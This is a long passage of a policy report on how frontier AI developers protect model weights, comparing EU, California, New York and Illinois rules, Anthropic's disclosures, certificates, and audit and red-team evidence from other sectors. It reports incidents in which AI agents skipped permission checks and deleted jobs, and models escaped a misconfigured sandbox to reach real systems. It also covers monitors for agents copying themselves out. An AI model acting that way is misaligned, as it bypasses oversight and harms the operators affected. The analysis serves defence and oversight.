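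This creates an incentive to be vague. A developer is liable if it promises an external red-team exercise every quarter and misses one, but it risks little by promising "regular testing". The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but a vague statement can be true. Customers and investors may counter this incentive by asking for details.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company covered, this is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A single penalty would therefore be a weak reason to spend tens of millions on security, though several violations would cost more and a public lawsuit could damage a company's reputation.

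California does not require an independent audit or an attack test. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of their precautions, but a developer could presumably comply by saying that it rarely uses third parties. Without an audit, the state may depend on employees to learn that a company has ignored its own framework. The law protects employees who report a violation if their work includes managing the risk of serious incidents. For example, a security engineer who knew that promised tests had never taken place could report this to the Attorney General.

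### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely tracks those of California and New York, requiring a framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. Neither California nor Illinois requires an attack test, so New York probably doesn't either.

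Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that New York's law doesn't require independent audits and has no whistleblower provisions. The state therefore lacks two ways to find out whether a developer is following its published security practices.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Act covers the same large developers as California's law and uses the same wording on the security of unreleased weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts on 1 January 2028. Annual audits start on that date too, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

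According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. "Internal controls" here has its accounting meaning of arrangements that keep a company to its own rules, such as giving senior staff the authority to carry them out. It does not mean security measures like hardware login keys.

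Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes "are actually operating as intended". This fairly captures what the audit adds for practices the developer has promised. If the developer promises two red-team exercises a year in its framework, the auditor should look for evidence of both, but if it promises none, the auditor has no missing exercise to report. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the published practices would stop a capable thief.

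The auditor's powers are also better suited to an audit than to adversarial testing. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents. The Act doesn't mention access to live systems, so it's unclear whether an auditor could insist even on testing an output cap by trying to send harmless data past it. The audit firm must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, but needs no experience of breaking into networks. Its report must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so readers may at least learn whether it did more than inspect documents.

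A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue.

Developers may also be able to avoid part of the audit, because the Act lets them comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. Among other conditions, this federal alternative must require independent audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reports, but it need not require an audit of its security practices. A developer that chose this route might therefore have no auditor checking how it protects its weights, depending on what the agency designates and how it reads the Act.

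### Reporting a real theft

Regulators could use real break-ins to check whether audits and tests work. If a developer's weights were stolen two months after it passed an audit, the state would have a strong reason to re-examine what the audit covered. But the California and Illinois laws treat the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, or to a catastrophe such as damage above $1 billion. A company that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it as such an incident.

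When a theft does meet the definition, California requires a report within 15 days and Illinois within 72 hours. The EU chapter requires companies to report serious breaches within five days, including any exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself, whether or not it causes injury. The AI Office is therefore more likely than either state to learn of a theft early, if the company notices it.

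### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Publish security practices? | Adequate security? | Independent audit? | Attack test? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, against attackers the company names, with a minimum | External review only if internal expertise is inadequate | Red-teaming "as appropriate", or a substitute | Voluntary; one way to comply with the binding AI Act |
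| California SB 53 | Yes | No set standard; the company must follow its own framework | No | No | Law; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in a framework | Probably as in California | No | Probably not | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No set standard; the company must follow its own framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Law; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

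The published documents may be redacted to protect cybersecurity, so an outsider will often see less than the second column suggests.

A large developer that operates in both Europe and the United States could fall under several of these instruments, and its promises under one may become enforceable under another. Suppose a company signs the EU Code and publishes a single framework for every jurisdiction, committing to two external red-team exercises a year. It could later argue under the Code that one exercise was appropriate, but in California missing the second would breach its own framework. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would have to check for both exercises.

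The company could avoid this by writing separate frameworks or leaving out the number of exercises. California and Illinois require it to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practice, but not to adopt any particular one. A regulator that wanted a dependable attack test would have to specify the attacker, the testers' minimum resources and how often they should try to reach the weights. Of these, the EU chapter specifies only a minimum attacker, and the California and Illinois laws specify none.

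## What do AI developers report about their own security testing?

AI developers publish far more about their security controls than about attempts to defeat them. Anthropic, for example, described how it protects its model weights several times between October 2024 and October 2026. It named the main controls and the attackers they are and are not meant to stop. It also reported that outside experts attack its systems, but not who the experts were, how long they had or how far they got.

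### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protections to what the model can do. In May 2025, the company applied its third grade of protection, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The ASL grades are separate from RAND's similarly numbered security levels.

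Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The scope covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state-backed groups whose attacks are broad and untargeted. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

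The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The standard doesn't cover an ordinary engineer who can request an hour on those systems. RAND counts insiders among OC3 attackers, so a company could meet the ASL-3 goal and still fall short of what SL3 is supposed to achieve. It could also fall short of the EU Code's minimum Security Goal, which includes insiders without exempting those who work with the weights.

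This exclusion used to be narrower. Anthropic's version history shows that until 14 May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision. A reasonable argument for the change is that people who legitimately handle weights are very hard to stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before ASL-3 took effect that month.

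Anthropic has also changed its explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers. In 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, so their stealing it would matter less. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one of a series in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, says instead that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations could be true of the same model, but the second is more worrying because it still applies when the model is worth stealing.

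By spring 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report in the series, Anthropic still excludes nation-state attackers with new attack methods and believes that no frontier developer can stop them. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing sites vary in how mature their security is, attackers' tools are improving faster than defences, and closing off other ways to misuse or copy a model makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

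### How the controls changed

For ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail. Staff who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. The fourth control, which Anthropic considered the most experimental, limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights.

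In May 2025 Anthropic called this limit "preliminary". It expected to lower the permitted rates over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. An auditor could therefore have recorded the control as present while Anthropic did not yet claim that it achieved its purpose. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Exceptions matter because a rule requiring a second approval doesn't protect a system that is exempt from it, but Anthropic didn't publish how many there were.

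Nine months later, Anthropic dropped the lists of required controls that its policy had used, along with broad goals, to define ASL-3. The company considered the lists "overly rigid" and kept only the goals. Its February 2026 report names ten notable controls, including those that limit outgoing data, require a second approval, make privileged users log in again every hour, and reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks. Removing the required lists gives engineers more freedom to replace a poor control with a better one. But auditors no longer have a fixed list to check ASL-3 against, so attack tests would have to supply more of the evidence.

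In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began hardening defences across the company. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Presumably at least some clusters had allowed more traffic until then, almost a year after the company first reported limits on outgoing data. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

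Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, according to its October 2026 roadmap. The public version omits details that could help an attacker. All full-time employees can read the full version, which probably helps teams coordinate, but a malicious employee could read it too.

The roadmap also describes a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move systems that serve models into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on corresponding physical security measures. The prototype therefore gives some evidence about whether researchers can work this way, but little about whether a thief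 could get in.

### Attack tests without published results

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, and to simulate insider threats and attacks through software suppliers. It also planned to red-team its buildings and to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. The company described these plans as non-binding.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that red-team exercises had helped it find oversights in its controls, and that "world-class" penetration testers would continue to probe its infrastructure. It didn't say whether any exercise had started with an insider's access, or whether anyone had tried to move stand-in data out of its systems. Its most specific published finding was that outside audits of the initial ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement.

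The same document discloses more about tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic named HackerOne as its partner for a programme that pays people who find ways around the model's safeguards, and reported that testers had found a small number of potentially effective workarounds. Anthropic had reason to treat the two kinds of test differently, because a company can often patch a filter quickly but may need months to fix a flaw in its network design.

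A casual reader can mistake tests of safeguards against misuse for tests of a developer's own security. In October 2026 Anthropic declared that it had achieved a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming". It had built an automated system to attack its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and it needed one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. The result is impressive for filter testing, but Anthropic's May 2026 wording of the goal already concerned safeguards against misuse, so completing it provides no evidence about the security of the servers that hold the model weights.

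The table compares four of Anthropic's accounts. An empty cell means the account contains no such information about protecting weights or containing models.

| Account | Attackers to stop | Attackers excluded | Controls named | Attack tests named | Testers | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Most non-state attackers, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | States targeting Anthropic; the best-resourced non-state groups; insiders who can reach weight systems | Four in detail, out of more than 100 new ones | Red-team exercises, penetration tests, bug bounty | Outside experts, unnamed | |
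| Weight-security appendix, February 2026 | Most non-state attackers, unsophisticated insiders | Nation-states with new attack methods; insiders who can reach weight systems | Ten | | | |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Nation-states with new attack methods; sophisticated insiders | Ten, with caveats on six redacted | Red-teaming of the system that monitors AI agents | One METR employee | Several new vulnerabilities, some since fixed |
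| Post on security work, August 2026 | | | Outgoing traffic blocked by default; fewer accounts with standing access; tighter isolation | Attempts by AI models to escape their sandboxes | Anthropic | |

Of the tests in the table, the METR exercise comes closest to a named outside attack with a published result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. This system looks for harmful actions by the company's own AI agents, including attempts to copy themselves out. The monitoring is part of the defence against one kind of insider, but the exercise didn't test whether a human thief could reach the model weights.

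Anthropic has also published detection rates for an AI supervisor used in an earlier version of this monitoring. In a pilot test, the supervisor flagged 91 percent of 187 invented attack sequences, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and 98 percent of 46 others. It caught all five real sequences that staff had altered to include an attack. The company warned that this was an early evaluation. The test didn't cover the second filter, which discards false alarms before a person reviews them, so the detection rate for the whole pipeline could be lower.

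These figures are still useful, and an attacker can't learn from them how to avoid the supervisor. A developer could likewise report how many simulated thefts of weights its security staff noticed, and how long the staff took to notice them. Anthropic's accounts of weight security contain no such figures. Publishing them would carry some risk, since a low number of detections would encourage thieves, but the developer could keep the details of each attempt private.

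### What real incidents add

Anthropic has been more forthcoming about real failures. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August 2026 report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. None of the agents were monitored, and Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions. An agent that did less obvious damage might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

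In another case, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights. Its response was fast, but the two weeks of access suggest that its detection was weaker. Ideally, a red-team exercise would measure both detection and response.

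The incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 had a simpler cause. An outside organisation was evaluating Claude models in an environment that should have had no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured it. The models got online and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic maintains that its internal security played no part, but admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, without adequately checking that the environment was sealed.

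Anthropic's response combines a control baseline with an attack test. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the environment offline by default and to verify the configuration before each evaluation. Testers should then instruct the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Anthropic follows the same practices internally. They are designed to contain a model, but the same sequence of setting a written rule, checking the settings and attempting a breach would also suit the protection of stored weights from theft.

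### Other developers' targets

Frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 differ in how clearly they name an attacker. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models, so they don't show which level Google had reached. xAI claimed in its Risk Management Framework that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's Frontier AI Framework names no particular attacker. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, a standard that is open to interpretation.

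OpenAI was unusual in naming a tester. In March 2025 it announced that SpecterOps, a security company, was carrying out continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Naming the company lets outsiders judge whether the testers are competent. But OpenAI didn't disclose in the announcement what SpecterOps had found, or whether reaching the model weights was one of the testers' goals.

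A promise to hire red teams is probably easier to enforce if it appears in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists both. Anthropic wrote the framework to meet California's law, so the framework's commitments are binding. The scaling policy is voluntary, and after rewriting it in February, the company had revised it three times by late May 2026.

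### What the certificates cover

In May 2025 Anthropic held several certificates that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Many technology companies hold these two, mainly because business customers ask for them.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add subjects such as availability and privacy. For a Type 1 report the accountant examines the design of the controls on a single date, while for Type 2 they also sample records to see whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months. A Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that, for example, the company closed accounts when staff left. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews how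 well they work. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 strictly requires a red-team exercise.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor checks each service against a baseline drawn from the NIST catalogue. The assessment normally includes a penetration test, on a schedule that FedRAMP sets. This makes FedRAMP approval stronger evidence than the other two for the systems it covers.

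A company has considerable control over which systems a security assessment covers. A SOC 2 report covers the system that management describes, an ISO 27001 certificate covers a stated scope, and a FedRAMP approval applies within a defined boundary around one service. Customers care most about their own data, so these boundaries often follow the product they use. That product needs a copy of the model weights to run, so some weight storage may fall inside the boundary. A training cluster that customers never use, along with its checkpoints and experimental models, can easily fall outside it.

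Anthropic listed its certificates in the ASL-3 report without stating whether they cover training clusters or every place where it stores weights. To find out, an outsider would have to read the system description in the SOC 2 report and the scope statement on the ISO certificate. Even if both audits covered every system, neither would show how capable an attacker the controls could stop. A SOC 2 report therefore can't establish a RAND security level, although the controls that the accountant examined may count towards one.

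### Outside estimates

Few outsiders have tried to estimate which RAND level developers have reached, and their estimates rest on judgement rather than tests. For example, RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, places a fictional leading developer at about SL2 and working towards SL3. The estimate therefore reflects what well-informed forecasters found plausible.

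Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop the most capable states. This statement is better evidence in one respect, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness of its own. But Anthropic knows much less about its rivals' defences, and the claim that nobody does better is also convenient for Anthropic. The statement suggests that Anthropic had not reached SL4 by August 2026. It is harder to tell whether it had reached SL3, since its stated goal omits some of the insiders SL3 should stop.

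Outsiders can't assess security much better without more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It places the best current practice on the lowest of four levels of audit assurance, where assessors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system rather than the whole organisation. The security of model weights depends on the whole organisation, including its buildings, suppliers and staff, so these assessments largely miss it. Some of the paper's contributors work for bodies that assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market, but the developers' own documents are consistent with the finding.

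Brundage and colleagues add that when developers do let outsiders see more, the terms are rarely public, and the company can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Much of this deeper work also concerns models. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers examined the measures that prevent misuse of its models.

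Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's structure, to request a wider, outside review of the Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. A reviewer with the unredacted text could find out which six of the ten controls carry caveats, but someone would still have to attack the controls to learn whether a thief could exploit those caveats.

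## What do audits and red-team exercises each find and miss?

Audits are good at finding missing controls across a whole organisation. Red-team exercises examine much less of the organisation, but they show how an attacker could combine weaknesses and whether anyone would notice. AI developers have published too few results to show how well either method works for them, so most of the evidence comes from banks, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

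### Which controls go with fewer losses?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that compared organisations' security controls with outcomes such as insurance claims and infected computers. The studies measured different things in different ways, so the review looked for controls that ranked highly in several of them. The strongest predictor of incidents was an organisation's attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider can try to get in, followed by how quickly it installed security updates.

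An organisation's attack surface depends partly on its size. In one of the studies, the number of addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding tens of security measures to the model raised that figure by only 3 percentage points. A developer that opens many new data centres may therefore have more incidents even if its controls stay as good as before.

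The insurance broker Marsh linked companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that did not harden their systems, for example by closing connections they didn't need, were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as companies that did. The ratio was 2.92 for tight control of administrators' accounts and 1.44 for multi-factor login, the lowest of the 11 controls that Marsh tested.

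The result for multi-factor login is odd, because a study of individual Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may introduce it unevenly, leaving some accounts exposed, or that Marsh's large clients face attackers who can get around it. They conclude that how a company runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, and they doubt that laws requiring specific controls would reduce risk.

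This is a problem for audits that record only whether a control exists. But an auditor can also measure how a company runs its controls, by counting the open connections on a network or the days between an update's release and its installation. The evidence therefore favors a baseline with measurable targets, such as installing critical updates within seven days, over one that requires "a patching policy".

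It is less useful for judging the controls closest to model weights. Many of the studies scanned networks from outside, so they cover web and mail servers well but internal defences poorly. Their outcomes are also mostly losses that someone noticed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights undetected, the developer would file no claim and would appear in an insurer's data as a company without an incident.

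### Firms that certify are different

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations against a short list of controls, such as keeping software up to date and restricting access to accounts. The controls address common internet attacks, including those by people with little technical skill. The basic certificate relies on a verified self-assessment. A higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

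For the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), consultants hired by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate under the scheme and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because organisations without a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, and the consultants suspected that both groups were overconfident.

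The insurance data look much stronger. DSIT cites a finding that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since published a figure of 92 percent from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. A 2026 UK government press release described the lower number of claims as "proving it works".

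The comparison doesn't prove that, because organisations choose whether to certify. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. These organisations may well have taken security more seriously to begin with. Certified organisations told the evaluators that they would very likely have installed the controls anyway.

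This effect can be large. Suppose careful firms have a 2 percent chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10 percent chance, and certification doesn't change either rate. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful, compared with 30 percent of the rest, certified firms will make 63 percent fewer claims. The two groups would have to differ much more than this to explain a 92 percent gap, so the controls probably do some good, though the insurance data don't show how much.

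Selection can also make good controls look ineffective. Woods and Seymour point out that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because attackers target them more. The same could happen to a leading AI developer. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, showed more generally how simple statistical relationships between security and harm lead to spurious results. A trial that offered certification to randomly chosen firms would help separate the effect of certification from selection, but none of the 18 studies in the review used this design.

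DSIT also repeats an estimate that the controls mitigate 99 percent of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. A closely related estimate of 98.5 percent came from an exercise on paper. Researchers drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random and asked whether the controls would protect four imaginary companies from the 137 that applied to them. They counted partial protection as a success and assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, which real companies often fail to do. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

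An organisation that holds one security certificate may still lack the controls required for another. The evaluators found 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42 percent of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the organisations had little reason to understate their security.

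### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft, an accredited supplier to the US government, hosted all the mailboxes.

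The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually good evidence about a real breach because the Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. The thieves had a copy of a signing key, a small secret file that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. As with model weights, a thief can use a copy while the original stays in place.

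Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked logins let it also open the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

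The State Department discovered the forged logins, which Microsoft had missed, through an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" that the department's security staff had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft developed 46 theories of how the thieves obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know which was right.

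The Board found that the US government's compliance requirements, including the FedRAMP baseline, "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore meet them while a seven-year-old key remained active. Other large cloud providers already had better protection. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system after an attack in 2009 and replaced keys automatically where it could. The requirements still had this gap, although the industry had known about the danger for more than a decade.

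FedRAMP assessments normally include a penetration test, so this was not a failure of audits alone. The table gives a rough judgement of how each method might have found the main weaknesses.

| Weakness | Audit | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| A key from 2016 was still active | Easy to find if the baseline sets a maximum age | Testers might never come across it |
| A consumer key opened organisations' mailboxes | Hard to find, since the fault lay in how two systems worked together | Easy to find if the testers start with a consumer key |
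| Microsoft missed the forged logins | An auditor can confirm that monitoring exists | Testers can forge a login and see whether anyone responds |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft | An auditor can check what the logs record and how long the company keeps them | Investigators can try to reconstruct the testers' route |

Two of the attack tests depend on giving the testers a key. After the theft, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate the group's attack but couldn't forge a login without the stolen key. An outside team working before the theft would have had the same problem, and would probably have spent its time on another route. An AI developer can avoid this problem by running a simulated insider exercise, in which the testers receive a credential at the start.

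Nobody knows how the theft happened, so nobody can say whether a better audit or a better test would have prevented it. Either could have limited the damage by leading Microsoft to disable the old key, which would have made it useless to the thieves.

### What CISA's red teams found

CISA also attacks American organisations with their permission and publishes some of the results. In 2022, its team attacked a large operator of critical infrastructure at the operator's request. CISA's *Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) reports that the team gained lasting access, moved between several sites, and reached systems next to the ones most important to the business, despite the organisation's "mature cyber posture".

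The organisation detected none of this, and nobody reacted even when the red team eventually tried to provoke a response. An auditor would probably have found monitoring software and staff assigned to watch it, but only an attack could show that this setup failed to detect an intruder.

The exercise also showed that multi-factor login kept the team out of one sensitive system. This helps to explain the puzzling insurance result, because the control worked where the team met it but did not stop them from crossing much of the network. The team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time. A report that recorded only whether the team reached its target would make that system look safer than it was.

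CISA's *Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization* (2024) describes a longer exercise, which started in early 2023 and lasted eight months according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). The team imitated a state's hackers without warning the agency's defenders, and measured how long such attackers could stay in the network. An audit does not measure this, but it matters a great deal to a developer that limits data transfer speeds to delay the theft of its weights. Such a limit fails if copying the weights takes five months and the defenders take eight to find the intruder.

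A third report, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), describes another exercise that an infrastructure operator requested. The team got in through a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets someone run commands remotely. Another company had left it there after an earlier security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a summary for the water industry. From there, the team took over a domain controller, which manages accounts and permissions across a network. The team also reached a dashboard that staff use to run industrial equipment, according to CISA's announcement.

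Because the team started from the forgotten program, it showed how far an attacker could go after finding it, but not how hard it would have been to get in without it. HSToday's *CISA's Red Team Assessment* attributes the team's success to insufficient controls and outdated configurations. Auditors can check for outdated configurations, and a thorough inventory might also have turned up the forgotten program. But auditors would have had more difficulty predicting that an attacker could get from that program to the industrial controls.

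These three reports can't show how often American organisations would fail such an exercise, because two of the organisations volunteered and CISA publishes cases that hold lessons for others. The insurance data has a similar selection problem.

### Simulated attacks on British finance

The UK's CBEST programme is less selective. It tests the live systems of important banks, insurers and market operators, under their regulators' supervision. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 assessments in which testers imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their attacks often started with a compromised supplier or deceived staff.

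The testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. Because this is not a success rate, it is little guide to how well the defences worked overall. The weaknesses behind these successes are more informative. Some systems lacked updates, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares. Help desks gave callers access without properly checking who they were. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from those that run the business. Others had badly tuned alarms, including those meant to detect data leaving the network.

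Most of these weaknesses look minor when an auditor reports them one by one, but an attacker can combine them. For example, a tester might learn from a job advertisement which software a bank uses, then call the help desk and obtain a new password by pretending to be an employee. On a shared drive, the tester finds a spreadsheet containing an administrator's password, which also works on the live systems. An audit might have listed these four faults in separate chapters, each as medium priority. The exercise shows that together they are serious, and that fixing any of the last three would have stopped this attack.

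The Bank of England also collected the firms' own ratings of how well they gather and use intelligence about attackers. Firms rated themselves above their targets in every category, which the Bank took as a sign that they had well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats. Yet testers in the same programme exploited weak detection. Both findings can be true because a firm can follow news about attackers closely and still tune its alarms badly. A developer's high score on its own questionnaire therefore can't replace a test in which someone attempts a theft.

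Red-team exercises leave gaps too. Testers who get in through the help desk don't need to examine the bank's encryption, its backups or the locks on its server rooms, whereas an auditor with a list of 300 controls would at least have looked at all three.

### Do red teams only rediscover the basics?

A sceptic could read this as an argument against red teams. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes firms that did not update systems even though they had access to lists of known flaws. The Bank of England matched every weakness in its report to an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing security. If each problem was already covered in the guide, the firms could presumably have saved money by following it.

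The objection is partly right, since a red team is an expensive way to find a missing update. But a list can include a problem without helping anyone find every instance of it. Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 computers lack an important update. An auditor who inspects 60 computers at random has about an 11 percent chance of picking at least one of them. An attacker can scan for all 20 and needs only one. The company could also scan every computer itself, so the example supports more thorough audits as much as it supports red teams.

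The entries in NIST's guide are also broad. The Bank of England matches badly tuned alarms, missed data theft and poor inspection of network traffic to the same entry on monitoring, and almost any failure to notice an attack would fit that entry. A bank could buy good monitoring software, satisfy an auditor on that entry, and discover only in a red-team exercise that the software doesn't flag a slow transfer to an unfamiliar address.

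CISA's 2022 red-team exercise is the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. The organisation had a mature security programme, and its multi-factor login worked against a skilled team. More updates and stronger passwords might have slowed the team, but they would not have revealed that the organisation's defenders could miss an attack even when the team was trying to get caught.

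## How can the theft of model weights be tested safely?

An exfiltration test checks whether someone who has gained access to the model weights could copy them out, and whether the defenders would stop the theft in time. The testers move stand-in data instead of the real weights, so the test can reveal gaps in the defenses without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

NIST's control SC-7(10) already requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency they set. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, a third-party copy of the text, lists the control under FedRAMP High, the baseline that RAND includes in SL4. The control doesn't specify where the testers start or how much data they try to move. A developer could arguably comply by emailing one dummy file to an outside address each year, which would reveal almost nothing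 about the safety of its weights.

### Planning the test

A useful test plan sets a goal that the testers can clearly reach or miss, such as moving 10 GB of stand-in data from the training cluster to an outside machine without anyone stopping them. It also specifies where they start, such as the public internet, an employee's laptop or the weight server itself. This starting point determines which defences the test covers.

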